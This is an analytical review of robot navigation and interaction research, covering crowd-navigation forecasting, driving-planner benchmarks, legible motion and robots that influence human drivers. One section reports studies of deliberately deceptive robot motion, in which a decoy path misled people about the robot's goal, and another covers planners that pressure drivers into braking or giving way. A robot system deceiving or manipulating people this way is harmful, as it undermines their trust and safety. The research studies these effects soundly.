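Stratton and colleagues had pairs of participants build towers of coloured blocks at six small tables around the edge of a 3.5-metre square, while a robot drove from table to table. To follow the instructions, each person had to go back and forth across the square, so they kept meeting the robot. The analysis covers 80 people. Half took part at the University of Michigan with a Stretch, a slim 24.5-kilogram robot, and half at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse with a PR2, which weighs 227 kilograms and is about twice as wide.

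Each pair did the task five times. The controller used a different model of people each time but was otherwise the same, with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second. The last two columns give each model's average forecast error over the next 4.8 seconds.

| Model | What the robot assumed | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Nobody is there | – | – |
| Static | People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
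| Constant velocity | People keep walking as they are | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | A neural network forecasts everyone jointly, including the robot | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | People and robot cooperate, and the software optimises both paths | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

The researchers expected lower forecast error to make the team more productive and the participants more comfortable. They measured team productivity as the average of the rates at which a participant and the robot reached their goals. At both sites, lower error was associated with lower team productivity, and it had no significant relationship with people's ratings of workload or discomfort. The one clear benefit of lower error was that people sped up and slowed down less.

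Teams were less productive with robots that used the two cooperation-based models, the Human Scene Transformer and CoHAN, than with the robot that ignored people. The transformer caused less discomfort than that robot, but about as much as the static and constant-velocity models. CoHAN caused more discomfort than either of those simple models, and people took less direct paths around the CoHAN robot than around any other version.

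This is a poor argument for ignoring people, because the productivity measure includes the robot's own progress, and a robot that never makes way for anyone reaches more tables. People can also step around a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second more easily than one moving at walking pace. Stratton and colleagues found that people walked faster when the robot took longer routes, so the robot probably gained some of its efficiency by slowing people down.

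The study also did not test plan-conditioned prediction. In the controller's equations, the forecast depends on how the people and the robot have moved so far, and the controller scored 2,000 candidate motions using one joint forecast from the transformer. The robot therefore could not compare how someone would react if it went left with how they would react if it went right. The results are evidence against these two cooperative forecasters in a cramped room, but they provide little evidence about planners that make a separate forecast for each plan.

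### What average error leaves out

The standard measure of a forecaster is average displacement error, the mean distance between the predicted positions $\hat{p}_t$ and the true positions $p_t$:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert$$

Two forecasts with the same average error can affect a robot's behaviour differently. If a forecast places a walker half a metre too close to the robot's path at every step, the robot would make a needless detour. If it places the walker half a metre too far from the path, the robot might pass much too close. Stratton and colleagues give the example of a forecast that underestimates someone's speed, so that the robot expects to have time to cross in front and blocks the person's way. Among forecasts with nearly the same average error, they found that the errors in speed and in directness of path still varied widely.

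None of the forecasts was very accurate either. The lowest average error was 0.93 metres, which is more than a quarter of the width of the square and further than the robot could drive in three seconds. The study shows that the differences among these models did not help, but it cannot show what a much better forecast would do.

An earlier experiment also raised doubts about forecast accuracy. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) put a neural network called S-GAN into the controller of a self-balancing robot, which crossed a small laboratory space with one or three people. Some participants walked naturally, some, as instructed, ignored the risk of collision, and some suddenly turned back. When it sampled 20 forecasts, the network was more accurate than the constant-velocity model in all three conditions. For people walking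 naturally, its average error was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 metres for the constant-velocity model.

The robot was not significantly safer or faster with the better forecasts. But with only 10 or 20 trials per model in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The controller also chose among only ten directions of travel and looked one second ahead, so a better forecast could change few of its decisions. Poddar and colleagues suggest another reason. Their network forecast the robot's motion along with everyone else's, so its forecast of the people might no longer hold if the controller chose a different path for the robot. Participants said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with S-GAN, a difference that the measures of distance and time did not capture.

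### Who made room for whom

Stratton and colleagues also asked whether people had cooperated with the robot at all. They used a measure called responsibility, which estimates how much each agent does to resolve a coming collision. The score is positive if an agent's movement helps avoid the collision, negative if it makes the collision more direct, and zero if the agent does not change course or no collision is coming.

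| Site | Robot avoiding person | Person avoiding robot |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.0316 | −0.0412 |
| Toulouse | 0.1830 | 0.0240 |

At both sites, the robot did significantly more to avoid people than they did to avoid it. In Michigan, people on average moved further into the robot's way. These averages include moments when nobody was on a collision course, so the signs of the scores and the differences between them are more informative than their sizes. Michigan participants often reached around the small robot to place a block at a table it was obstructing. The measure may count this as moving towards a collision, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that someone was uncooperative.

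CoHAN assumes that people and the robot cooperate equally, and it did worst in Michigan, where people cooperated least. Its error was 0.56 metres higher there than in Toulouse, compared with an increase of 0.11 to 0.22 metres for the other models. This supports the explanation that modelling cooperation failed because people did not cooperate. The August 2026 merging comparison suggests a similar problem, since it attributes several collisions to planners overestimating cooperation, though the drivers were simulated.

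People in Toulouse may have made more room because the PR2 is much harder to ignore than the Stretch, but the two groups also differed in age and country, and Stratton and colleagues say they cannot separate these effects. These scores should not be applied to traffic, because a driver facing a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour has a much stronger reason to give way than someone building a tower beside a slow robot.

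### How driving benchmarks treat other drivers

Most comparisons of driving planners use recorded traffic. In open-loop testing, the car follows the route a human driver took, and the software's plan scores higher the closer it is to that route. In closed-loop testing, the software drives a simulated car, so its decisions affect where the car goes next. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a widely used benchmark that offers both kinds of test and uses 1,282 hours of driving in four cities.

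Other drivers may not react to the simulated car even in closed-loop testing. In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, they repeat their recorded movements whatever that car does. Suppose a driver in the recording did not slow down because the human-driven car stayed in its own lane. If a planner now moves towards that driver's lane, the replayed driver still does not slow down. A planner that correctly predicts how a real driver would respond is therefore wrong in the simulation, while a forecast that ignores the robot's plan can be exactly right. This can lower the score of a planner that expects reactions, and the test cannot measure any benefit from causing them.

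In the reactive mode, simulated drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following the car ahead at a safe distance. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths, because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that the simulated drivers take no account of cars in adjacent lanes, so they ignore a car that edges towards them and then brake too hard once it has moved in.

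A planner's score for each scene is

$$\text{score} = \prod_i m_i \times \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers $m_i$ can reduce the score to zero, for example after a serious collision that was the planner's fault. The $s_j$ are partial scores between 0 and 1 for time to collision (weight $w_j = 5$), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). A planner that gets half the available score for progress and the full score for everything else gets 84 out of 100, so it loses little by driving hesitantly.

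### BIBeR and INTERACT

BIBeR, the planner that Distelzweig and colleagues introduced in *Driving is a Game* in December 2025, combines a learned forecaster with iterated best response. It starts with up to 128 candidate plans for the robot car and five forecast trajectories for each nearby driver. In each of ten rounds, it updates the weight $w$ of every trajectory:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w\, e^{cR}$$

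The reward $R$ is higher for trajectories that avoid the other cars' likely positions, make progress and are comfortable. The confidence $c$ is higher if a driver's recent movements fit the revised forecasts better than the original ones. If one of a driver's trajectories has a reward 1 higher than another, a single round multiplies its weight relative to the other by 2.7 at full confidence and by 1.6 at a confidence of 0.5. The robot always updates first, which may favour outcomes in which it goes first, as in the earlier merging game.

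The most useful comparison is with SPDM, a planner that generates the same candidate plans but forecasts everyone else at constant velocity.

| Scenes | Rule-based traffic: SPDM | Rule-based traffic: BIBeR | Learned traffic: SPDM | Learned traffic: BIBeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14, mostly routine | 92.72 | 92.75 | 88.53 | 87.36 |
| Test14-random | 92.54 | 93.01 | 89.50 | 86.50 |
| Test14-hard | 80.75 | 83.00 | 75.01 | 75.72 |
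| Lane changes | 84.07 | 84.53 | 63.40 | 70.03 |

In the learned traffic, a neural network called SMART, trained on recordings of how drivers respond to one another, controls the other cars. BIBeR gained 6.6 points in lane changes in this traffic but lost 1.2 and 3.0 points in the two more routine sets. The version of BIBeR tested in rule-based traffic first discards unsafe plans using constant-velocity forecasts, because the learned forecaster predicted rule-based cars poorly.

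BIBeR differs from SPDM both in using learned forecasts and in modelling mutual influence, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference contributes. *INTERACT* separates the two effects by changing the forecasts that its planner uses for its five rough plans.

| Forecast used by INTERACT | Test14-hard | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, separate for each rough plan | 85.35 | 89.07 |
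| Learned, same for every plan | 85.49 | 84.71 |
| Constant velocity | 84.11 | 85.28 |

In lane changes, the learned forecast was no better than constant velocity until the planner conditioned it on the robot's plan, which added 4.4 points without increasing collisions. There was no gain on the hard scenes. Together, these results are the most direct evidence from these benchmarks that modelling mutual influence can help, and that the benefit depends on the situation.

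There are only 30 lane-change scenes, so one complete failure can lower the average by about 3 points. The other cars were rule-based. Such drivers brake whenever a car moves in front of them, which may reward a planner for merging more boldly than would be safe among people. Testing INTERACT in SMART traffic would create a different problem, because INTERACT also uses SMART to forecast the other drivers and so would have an unusually good model of them.

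A planner can do well on these benchmarks without explicit forecasts. TerraZero is a driving policy that learned by playing against copies of itself. On interPlan, a set of 80 difficult handmade scenes, it scored 70.9, compared with 58.3 for INTERACT. On the full set of 335 scenes, INTERACT led by 79.1 to 71.3.

### Why the gains are small

One explanation is that most test scenes involve little interaction. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows its lane and predicts that everyone else will keep a constant velocity, scores 92.1 on Val14, only about a point below INTERACT. On interPlan, it scores 41.9. BIBeR and INTERACT both gained most in lane changes, which fits this explanation well. But interPlan's scenes are rare and difficult by design, so its scores do not show how often a car on an ordinary journey would benefit.

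Unrealistic traffic is another possible cause. BIBeR's gain in lane changes was much larger with learned drivers than with rule-based ones, though the planner versions also differed. Hagedorn and colleagues tested 14 planners with SMART traffic and found that nearly all the overall scores fell, but many planners did better in lane changes and turns. Rule-based traffic had made driving look easier overall but hidden some planners' ability to interact.

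Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replayed the original human driver's route among simulated cars. The route scored 75.9 out of 100 with cars that followed the rule-based model and 94.3 with cars that followed a learned one. This suggests that rule-based drivers leave less room than real ones did. However, the learned model controls only the cars most likely to interact with the test car. The rest repeat their recorded movements, which the human driver's route naturally fits.

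Results also differ between learned simulators. The score of PlanTF, a planner that imitates human drivers, rose from 60.3 to 73.4 on Test14-hard when Peng and colleagues replaced the rule-based traffic with their own model. In the BIBeR experiments, PlanTF's score fell from 61.6 to 57.5 when SMART replaced the rule-based traffic. A small gain or loss in one simulator is therefore weak evidence of how a planner would perform on real roads.

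Poor forecasts of people may also be to blame. *INTERACT* describes the benefit of general forecasting models for interactive planning as "marginal", citing an experiment by Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). They gave several planners that integrate prediction with planning either perfect forecasts, showing what the other cars would actually do, or no forecasts at all. Removing the forecasts generally made the planners worse, but perfect forecasts did not make them significantly better. On interPlan, a plan-conditioned planner called DTPP scored 37.3 with its own forecasts, 25.1 with perfect ones and 21.7 with none.

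INTERACT suggests that one limitation of general forecasters is that most ignore the robot's plan. The experiment it cites shows that these planners used accurate forecasts poorly. It does not establish INTERACT's point, because in reactive traffic the perfect forecasts already included the other cars' responses to each plan. DTPP learned to score plans alongside its own imperfect forecasts, so perfect ones may have differed from the input it was trained on. Perfect forecasts reduced DTPP's collisions on interPlan, but its overall score fell.

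Distelzweig and colleagues argue that the planners' main weakness was their choice of candidate plans. Many of the learned planners rarely proposed a lane change, and a planner cannot choose a manoeuvre it has not proposed, however good its forecasts are. Giving PDM-Closed 60 candidates instead of 15 raised its interPlan score only from 41.9 to 43.0, because all the candidates stayed close to the same lane. SPDM, whose 60 candidates included neighbouring lanes, scored 63.7 even though it still forecast everyone at constant velocity. That gain of about 20 points is much larger than any gain INTERACT got from conditioning its forecasts.

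Accurate forecasts can still help a planner that can use them. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines the forecasts inside neural networks that drive by reading the networks' internal states. When the researchers replaced wrong forecasts with correct ones, the networks often changed route or speed and produced plans with fewer collisions. In near-collisions, the networks had attended to the critical vehicle too late. Better forecasts of that one vehicle could matter a great deal, even if they barely changed the average forecast error across the whole scene.

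## Legible and predictable motion

People also have to predict what the robot will do. The leader-follower planners described earlier avoid this problem by assuming that the person already knows the robot's plan. Dragan drops that assumption in another line of work. People infer what the robot is doing from its motion and act on that belief, so the robot can choose its motion partly to influence what they infer.

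In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects, and legible if it lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

The formulas appear in a longer paper, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Let $C$ be the cost that the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path. A trajectory $\mathbf{x}_R$ that reaches the goal $G$ is more predictable the more probable it is given that goal:

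$$P(\mathbf{x}_R \mid G) \propto e^{-C(\mathbf{x}_R)}$$

Legibility reverses the inference. Let $\mathbf{x}_R^{0:t}$ be the part of the trajectory that the observer has seen by time $t$. The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on early moments:

$$\text{legibility}(\mathbf{x}_R) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G \mid \mathbf{x}_R^{0:t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}, \qquad f(t) = T - t$$

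The probability inside the integral comes from Bayes' rule. If $V_G(x)$ is the lowest cost of reaching $G$ from position $x$, then

$$P(G \mid \mathbf{x}_R^{0:t}) \;\propto\; P(G)\, \frac{e^{-C(\mathbf{x}_R^{0:t}) - V_G(x_R^t)}}{e^{-V_G(x_R^0)}}$$

The fraction compares the cost of reaching $G$ via the robot's path so far with the cost of going there directly. A goal becomes less probable if the path so far would be a detour on the way to it.

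Suppose a robot's hand is about to reach for one of two objects. Both are 40 centimetres in front of it, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. An observer initially considers both objects equally likely to be the target. The observer also expects short paths, and considers a path that is 5 centimetres longer than another to be about 37 percent as probable. The robot's target is the right-hand object. Its hand can go straight there or curve outwards, so that it is 8 centimetres to the right of its starting point after 10 centimetres and 12 centimetres to the right after 20.

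| Path | Probability of right-hand object after 10 cm | After 20 cm | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 58% | 71% | 41.2 cm |
| Bowed to the right | 73% | 87% | 43.7 cm |

The direct path is more predictable. Someone who knew the goal would consider it about 1.6 times as probable as the bowed one. But the start of the direct path would suit the left-hand object almost as well, so it reveals the goal late. The bowed path reveals the goal earlier because it would be a poor way to reach the left-hand object.

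Legibility and predictability conflict only when the situation is ambiguous. If the objects were on opposite sides of the hand, the direct path would be legible too. With three objects in a row, the most legible way to reach the middle one is also the direct path, since curving to either side would suggest a different object.

### When exaggeration goes too far

The legibility formula is flawed because it does not penalise detours. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever object the robot is reaching for, so it cancels out when the observer compares the objects. In the same example, the formula makes the right-hand object more probable the further right the hand swings, but real observers may conclude that the robot has broken down or is heading somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost $C$ of the trajectory and maximise legibility only below that cap.

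In one experiment, 297 people each watched a dot move towards one of two goals and stopped the video when they knew which. Scores rose as the cap on exaggeration increased from zero to 40, in the paper's units, and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a trajectory. They were more confident and more often right with a cap of 40 than with no exaggeration or a cap of 320. With a cap of 320, they were also more inclined to think the dot was going to neither goal.

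An earlier online experiment with 432 people compared one predictable and one legible trajectory for each of a dot, a human arm and HERB, a two-armed robot. On a scale that combined speed and correctness, the legible trajectories scored 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. People rated the predictable trajectories as closer to what they had expected, by 0.8 points out of 7. Both effects were statistically significant but small.

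For HERB, the path meant to be predictable matched people's expectations no better than the legible one. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach for the object, and got five different answers. One thought its large hand would go around the other object to avoid knocking it over, and another thought the robot could move only one joint at a time. The formulas depend on knowing what the observer considers efficient, and people may not agree on that for an unfamiliar robot.

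People only watched in these experiments. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that predictable and legible motion also improved performance when people did a physical task with a robot, and that their ratings of trust and comfort rose.

### Plans whose opening steps reveal the rest

Sometimes people know the robot's goal but not the order in which it will do things. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, look for plans in which the first $t$ actions make the remaining ones easy to guess. The planner maximises

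$$P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid G, a_1, \dots, a_t)$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are the robot's actions. When $t$ is zero, this is ordinary predictability, and the best plan is the most efficient one. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, after which target 4 is an obvious next stop but the order of the other three is unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, people can easily guess that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5.

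The researchers tested three planners online with 200 people. One took the shortest route, and the other two chose routes that would be clearest after one stop or after two. Each participant saw the robot make zero, one or two stops and then predicted the remaining stops. Predictions were most accurate when participants saw the number of stops the planner had assumed, although the one-stop and two-stop planners did not differ significantly after two stops.

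People's preferences followed a similar pattern. Those who saw no stops preferred the shortest-route robot, and those who saw one stop preferred the one-stop robot during the trials. Those who saw two stops preferred both of the other robots to the shortest-route one, but had no clear favourite between those two. Some of them found the two-stop robot easy to predict, but others called it "misleading" or complained about its strange starting points. One person who saw fewer than two stops wrote that the two-stop robot "almost seemed like it was trying to trip me up on purpose". A robot that makes its first steps less clear to make its later ones clearer can therefore annoy people who watch from the start.

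Fourteen people then worked with a real robot, steering a small toy robot to the third, fourth and fifth stops before the larger robot got there. They succeeded more often when the larger robot used the one-stop planner, and 12 of the 14 preferred it to the shortest-route planner. For the online layouts, the researchers had picked ones where the three planners chose different routes and the expected gain in clarity was large, which favoured the new method. In many other layouts the shortest route may already be clear enough.

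### Showing which side the robot will pass on

Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor can already tell that it is going to the far end, but they still need to know which side it will pass on. Passing on the left or the right can both be equilibria, so an early move to one side can settle the choice before the person and the robot get close.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, tested legible motion in a corridor 2 metres wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth placing stickers at each end while a Stretch robot repeatedly came the other way at about 0.33 metres per second. Each person encountered five versions of the robot, all of which predicted that the person would keep moving at a constant velocity and used the same kind of controller.

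One version of the robot's planner had no legibility term. Another had a term that rewarded the robot for making its destination clear. In a third, the robot signalled a passing side by steering towards an artificial goal to the left or right of its destination, and the researchers assigned the side at random. A fourth did the same but chose the side the person seemed less likely to take. The fifth, called Social Momentum, reinforced whichever passing side was already emerging from the motion of the robot and the person.

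| What the robot signalled | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence rating (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging passing side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 0.23 | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the person | 1.16 s | 0.19 | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 s | 0.18 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 s | 0.14 | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 0.09 | 4.62 |

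The researchers counted a conflict as resolved once the predicted gap between robot and person stayed above 0.8 metres. People sped up and slowed down less around the three robots that signalled a side. Of these three, they rated only the two adaptive robots as more competent than the robot that signalled nothing.

Signalling the destination did not help because both ends of the corridor lie on its centre line. The straight path was already predictable and legible, so the legibility term rewarded the robot for staying on that line, directly in the person's way. This robot did even less to avoid the person than the robot without the term.

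The study by Goyal and colleagues gives stronger evidence that early sideways movement helps than that it helps because people read the robot's intentions. A robot that moves aside early widens the predicted gap even if the person never looks at it. When the researchers asked people whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, the answers did not differ significantly between versions. The random-side robot helps rule out the explanation that the robots did better simply by keeping to the side people usually take, but it also moved out of the middle, so it could also have helped by making room.

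In a second experiment, another 45 people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. In the researchers' model, a more distracted observer is less certain about the robot's intentions, until at the extreme no movement can change the observer's belief. Conflicts still ended earlier with Social Momentum (2.35 seconds before closest approach) and the adaptive robot (1.78 seconds) than with the robot that signalled nothing (0.81 seconds), but people no longer rated the three robots differently. They may have picked up on the robot's movement without thinking about it, as Goyal and colleagues suggest, or the robot may have left them more room.

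All five robots were predict-then-plan systems, so a robot can model what people will believe without modeling how they will move in response.

### Slowing down early

A driver can signal in the same way by braking early for a pedestrian. Suppose a robot car travelling at 10 metres per second is 40 metres from a crossing where it will stop. If it holds its speed for two seconds and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the pedestrian cannot distinguish it during those two seconds from a car that will not stop. If it brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared from the start, it slows to 7.5 metres per second in the first two seconds, which a car that was not going to stop would have had no reason to do.

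The car that brakes early takes eight seconds to reach the crossing instead of six. Its overall delay may be less than two seconds if the pedestrian starts walking sooner and the car never has to stop completely.

A robot's motion can act as a signal even when its planner has no model of what people believe. Dragan describes a simulated robot car at a junction that would earn a higher reward if the other driver went first. The car began to back up, in effect signalling the driver to go. The planner found this manoeuvre by predicting the driver's actions, rather than by planning to change the driver's beliefs.

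### The same calculation with a decoy

If a robot can calculate which motion reveals its goal, it can also calculate which motion hides it. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, replace the true goal with a decoy:

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}_R} \int_0^T P(G_{\text{decoy}} \mid \mathbf{x}_R^{0:t})\, dt$$

To mislead the observer in the earlier example, the hand would curve left and then cut across to the right-hand object. Halfway there, the observer would give the true goal a probability of only 13 percent. A path that mirrors the legible one for the first 20 centimetres is 53.3 centimetres long, which is 29 percent longer than the direct path, compared with only 6 percent for the legible path. A robot can also use this calculation to check whether a planned motion would mislead people by accident.

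Twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which of two bottles a robot arm would grab, and take that bottle first. After two rounds of direct reaching, the arm made a deceptive reach. Afterwards, people rated the robot as a better opponent but trusted it less. Seven thought it had deceived them intentionally. Three of the other five attributed the odd path to the arm's mechanics, saying, for example, that it had to stretch. People may therefore fail to recognise deception even after it has worked on them.

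Deceiving people repeatedly is harder. In a six-round online experiment with 51 people, the decoy motion fooled everyone in the first round but was much less effective by the last. A robot that kept its motion ambiguous fooled people about half the time. The most effective robot used the decoy first and after that chose at random between deceptive and legible motion, so that people still had some reason to believe what they saw.

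### Viewpoint and the observer's expectations

An exaggerated movement helps only people who can see it. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that someone sitting beside a robot arm may hardly notice it curving to the right, because the movement is mostly towards or away from them. Their planner projects the path and the possible goals onto the observer's view, then calculates legibility in that view. If the goals are two bottles, the further one appears higher from the side, so the arm exaggerates upwards when reaching for it.

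With a simulated arm seen from two such angles, this raised the share of correct guesses from 20 to 44 percent. Most guesses were still wrong, and random guessing between the two bottles would have been right half the time. The adjusted path is also less clear from other angles, which is a problem for a robot with several people around it. A pedestrian meeting a robot head-on in a corridor can easily see it move sideways, but someone approaching from the side cannot.

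The same planner accounts for places where the observer cannot see the robot. The robot's motion while hidden does not change the observer's belief about its goal, so the robot moves efficiently there and exaggerates its motion only when visible. In a test with 94 people, this made the goal clearer than exaggerating throughout, for a path with the same duration and cost.

A better view does not help if the robot is wrong about what the observer expects, as HERB was. Dragan and Srinivasa propose learning each person's expectations from demonstrations, or letting people get used to how a robot moves. In their early results, familiarisation helped with fairly natural arm movements but had severe limits when the motion was less natural.

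## Robots that deliberately change what a person does

Legible motion changes what people believe about a robot. A planner that predicts people's reactions can also choose a motion to make someone do something, such as brake, change lanes or go first. This section covers influence within a single encounter, before people have learned the robot's habits and perhaps stopped reacting.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) defines a robot's behaviour as influential if it earns more reward than the robot's original behaviour and the person acts differently in response. This definition applies whether the influence is an unintended effect, a reaction that the planner predicts and uses, or something the designer wrote into the robot's objective.

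Unintended influence is hard to avoid. *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* (2018) reports that people changed direction to avoid a robot, that some also slowed down, and that changes in the robot's speed affected how they moved. In *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) propose a way to measure such effects. They add a force for the robot to the social force model, fit it to recorded pedestrians, and simulate the same walkers with and without that force. The difference between the two sets of paths is the robot's influence. A designer could use this to find the navigation software that disturbs people least, if the fitted force is realistic.

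At the other extreme, a robot's whole purpose can be to change people's behaviour. *Behavioral assessment of a humanoid robot when attracting pedestrians in a mall* (2021) describes a field experiment with a robot whose task was to get shoppers to stop and listen to a message.

### How a reward for efficiency produces influence

A robot can learn to use people's reactions even if nobody asks it to. Suppose a robot car is about to merge ahead of a driver. Let $m$ be how tightly it merges, measured as the braking rate that would fully restore the driver's comfortable gap, and let $b$ be the rate at which the driver brakes, both in metres per second squared. The driver dislikes braking and dislikes being too close:

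$$R_H = -\tfrac{1}{2}b^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(m-b)^2$$

The robot gains by merging tightly, because it gets into the lane sooner, but it also dislikes being too close:

$$R_R = m - \tfrac{1}{2}(m-b)^2$$

The robot gets no reward for making the driver brake. The driver's braking matters to it only through the size of the gap.

The driver's best response to a merge of tightness $m$ is to brake at $b = m/2$. A predict-then-plan robot that forecasts no braking chooses $m = 1$, and the driver brakes at 0.5, so the robot influences the driver unintentionally. A robot that models the driver's response can replace $b$ with $m/2$ in its reward, which becomes $m - m^2/8$. This is highest at $m = 4$, so the robot merges four times as tightly and the driver brakes at 2. If the designer also adds $b$ to the robot's reward, the best choice is $m = 6$ and the driver brakes at 3.

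| Influence | Tightness of merge | Driver's braking | Reward $R_R$ if driver responds | Reward $R_R$ if driver does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Foreseen and used | 4 | 2 | 2.0 | −4 |
| Written into the objective | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | −12 |

The rewards in the table leave out the bonus for braking. Using the driver's reaction more than doubles the robot's reward, but the robot loses heavily if the driver does not react. With the bonus, the robot gives up some of its own efficiency to make the driver brake harder.

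In a real planner, $m$ and $b$ are whole trajectories. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, shows how to calculate the driver's reaction to a small change in the robot's plan. At the driver's best response, no small change in the driver's actions improves $R_H$, so its gradient with respect to $\mathbf{u}_H$ is zero. The gradient must still be zero after the robot's plan changes slightly, which gives

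$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\, \partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

In the example, the driver's reaction is $-(1/{-2}) \times 1 = 1/2$, so the driver brakes half a unit harder for each unit of tightness. The planner multiplies this reaction by $\partial R_R / \partial \mathbf{u}_H$, the effect of the driver's actions on the robot's reward. A planner therefore has a reason to influence people whenever their actions affect its reward, and a collision penalty alone makes the reward depend on their actions.

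The same mechanism can also benefit the person. Dragan describes a robot that hands people objects to put on a shelf. People tend to take an object in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or change their grip to put it down. The robot's reward was the person's comfort over the whole task, so it held the object so that the most comfortable grasp was also a good one for placing it on the shelf.

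### The 2016 driving study

Sadigh and colleagues built a planner for cars that uses drivers' reactions in this way. It solves the nested leader-follower problem, so it needs the driver's reward function. The researchers found the weights in that function with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Their method assumes that drivers are noisily rational and picks the weights that make the driving recorded in a simulator most probable. In the 2016 study, the planner used one set of weights for every driver.

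The planner produced three behaviours that became well known, but they did not all come from the same kind of reward.

| What the robot car did | Expected reaction | What its reward asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Merged ahead of a driver | The driver brakes | In one version, a slower driver; in another, only the robot's own progress |
| Blocked two lanes | The driver moves to the third | A driver further to the left or right |
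| Backed up slightly at a junction | The driver goes first | A driver who crosses first |

According to Sadigh and colleagues, these behaviours arise from the optimisation, without hand-coded signals. This is true of the manoeuvres, since nobody programmed the car to reverse at a junction. But in the lane-blocking and backing-up cases, the researchers wrote the desired result into the reward. Merging ahead is the only case of the three where the result also came from the robot pursuing its own efficiency. When the researchers made the robot treat the driver as a moving obstacle, it merged behind.

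Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then drove in a simulator that showed the road from above, using a steering wheel and pedals. The control car had a reward for driving fast and avoiding collisions. The experimental car had the same reward plus a term for the desired effect, which was the negative square of the driver's speed, the driver's position across the road, or a reward for the driver crossing first.

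All three effects occurred. Drivers kept accelerating around the control car but slowed down when the experimental car merged in front of them. They moved further left or right, whichever the robot's reward favoured. At the junction, drivers typically crossed second with the control car, but significantly more of them crossed first with the experimental car.

Sadigh reports test statistics but no standard effect sizes. The result for speed, $F(1,160) = 228.5$, implies a partial eta squared of about 0.59, meaning that the change in the robot's reward accounted for about 59 percent of the variation in squared speed that other factors in the analysis did not explain. For lane position, the figure is about 33 percent. These are large effects, but the many observations came from only ten people. Real drivers moved in the intended direction, though not exactly as the model predicted.

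Dragan describes the study's baseline as a robot that treats the person as an obstacle, whereas Sadigh says the two cars differed in their rewards. If Sadigh's description is right, the experiment shows that a robot can cause an effect it is told to cause, but provides little evidence about whether using people's reactions makes a robot more efficient. The 2018 journal version does report that planning with the response model was more efficient than treating drivers as moving obstacles.

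### Persuading a driver to follow

The robot in the 2016 study assumed that it was the leader, whereas the robot of He and colleagues infers the driver's role and tries to turn a leader into a follower. This robot's reward is distance travelled, minus penalties for collisions and for accelerating or braking, with no term for the driver's role. The robot persuades drivers to give way because its planner predicts that it can then cover more distance.

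In the simulations, the robot started 20 metres from a junction at 4 metres per second, and the driver started at a similar distance and speed on the crossing road. Whoever reached the entrance to the junction first had right of way. When the robot used an older version of the model, which cannot plan to change the driver's role, it never went first against a driver who began as a leader. With persuasion, it went first in 87.8 percent of runs.

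The results depended on how willing the robot assumed the driver was to switch roles. Each row below covers 1,000 runs in which the driver began as a leader.

| True probability of switching | Probability the robot assumed | Robot went first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 86.3% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |

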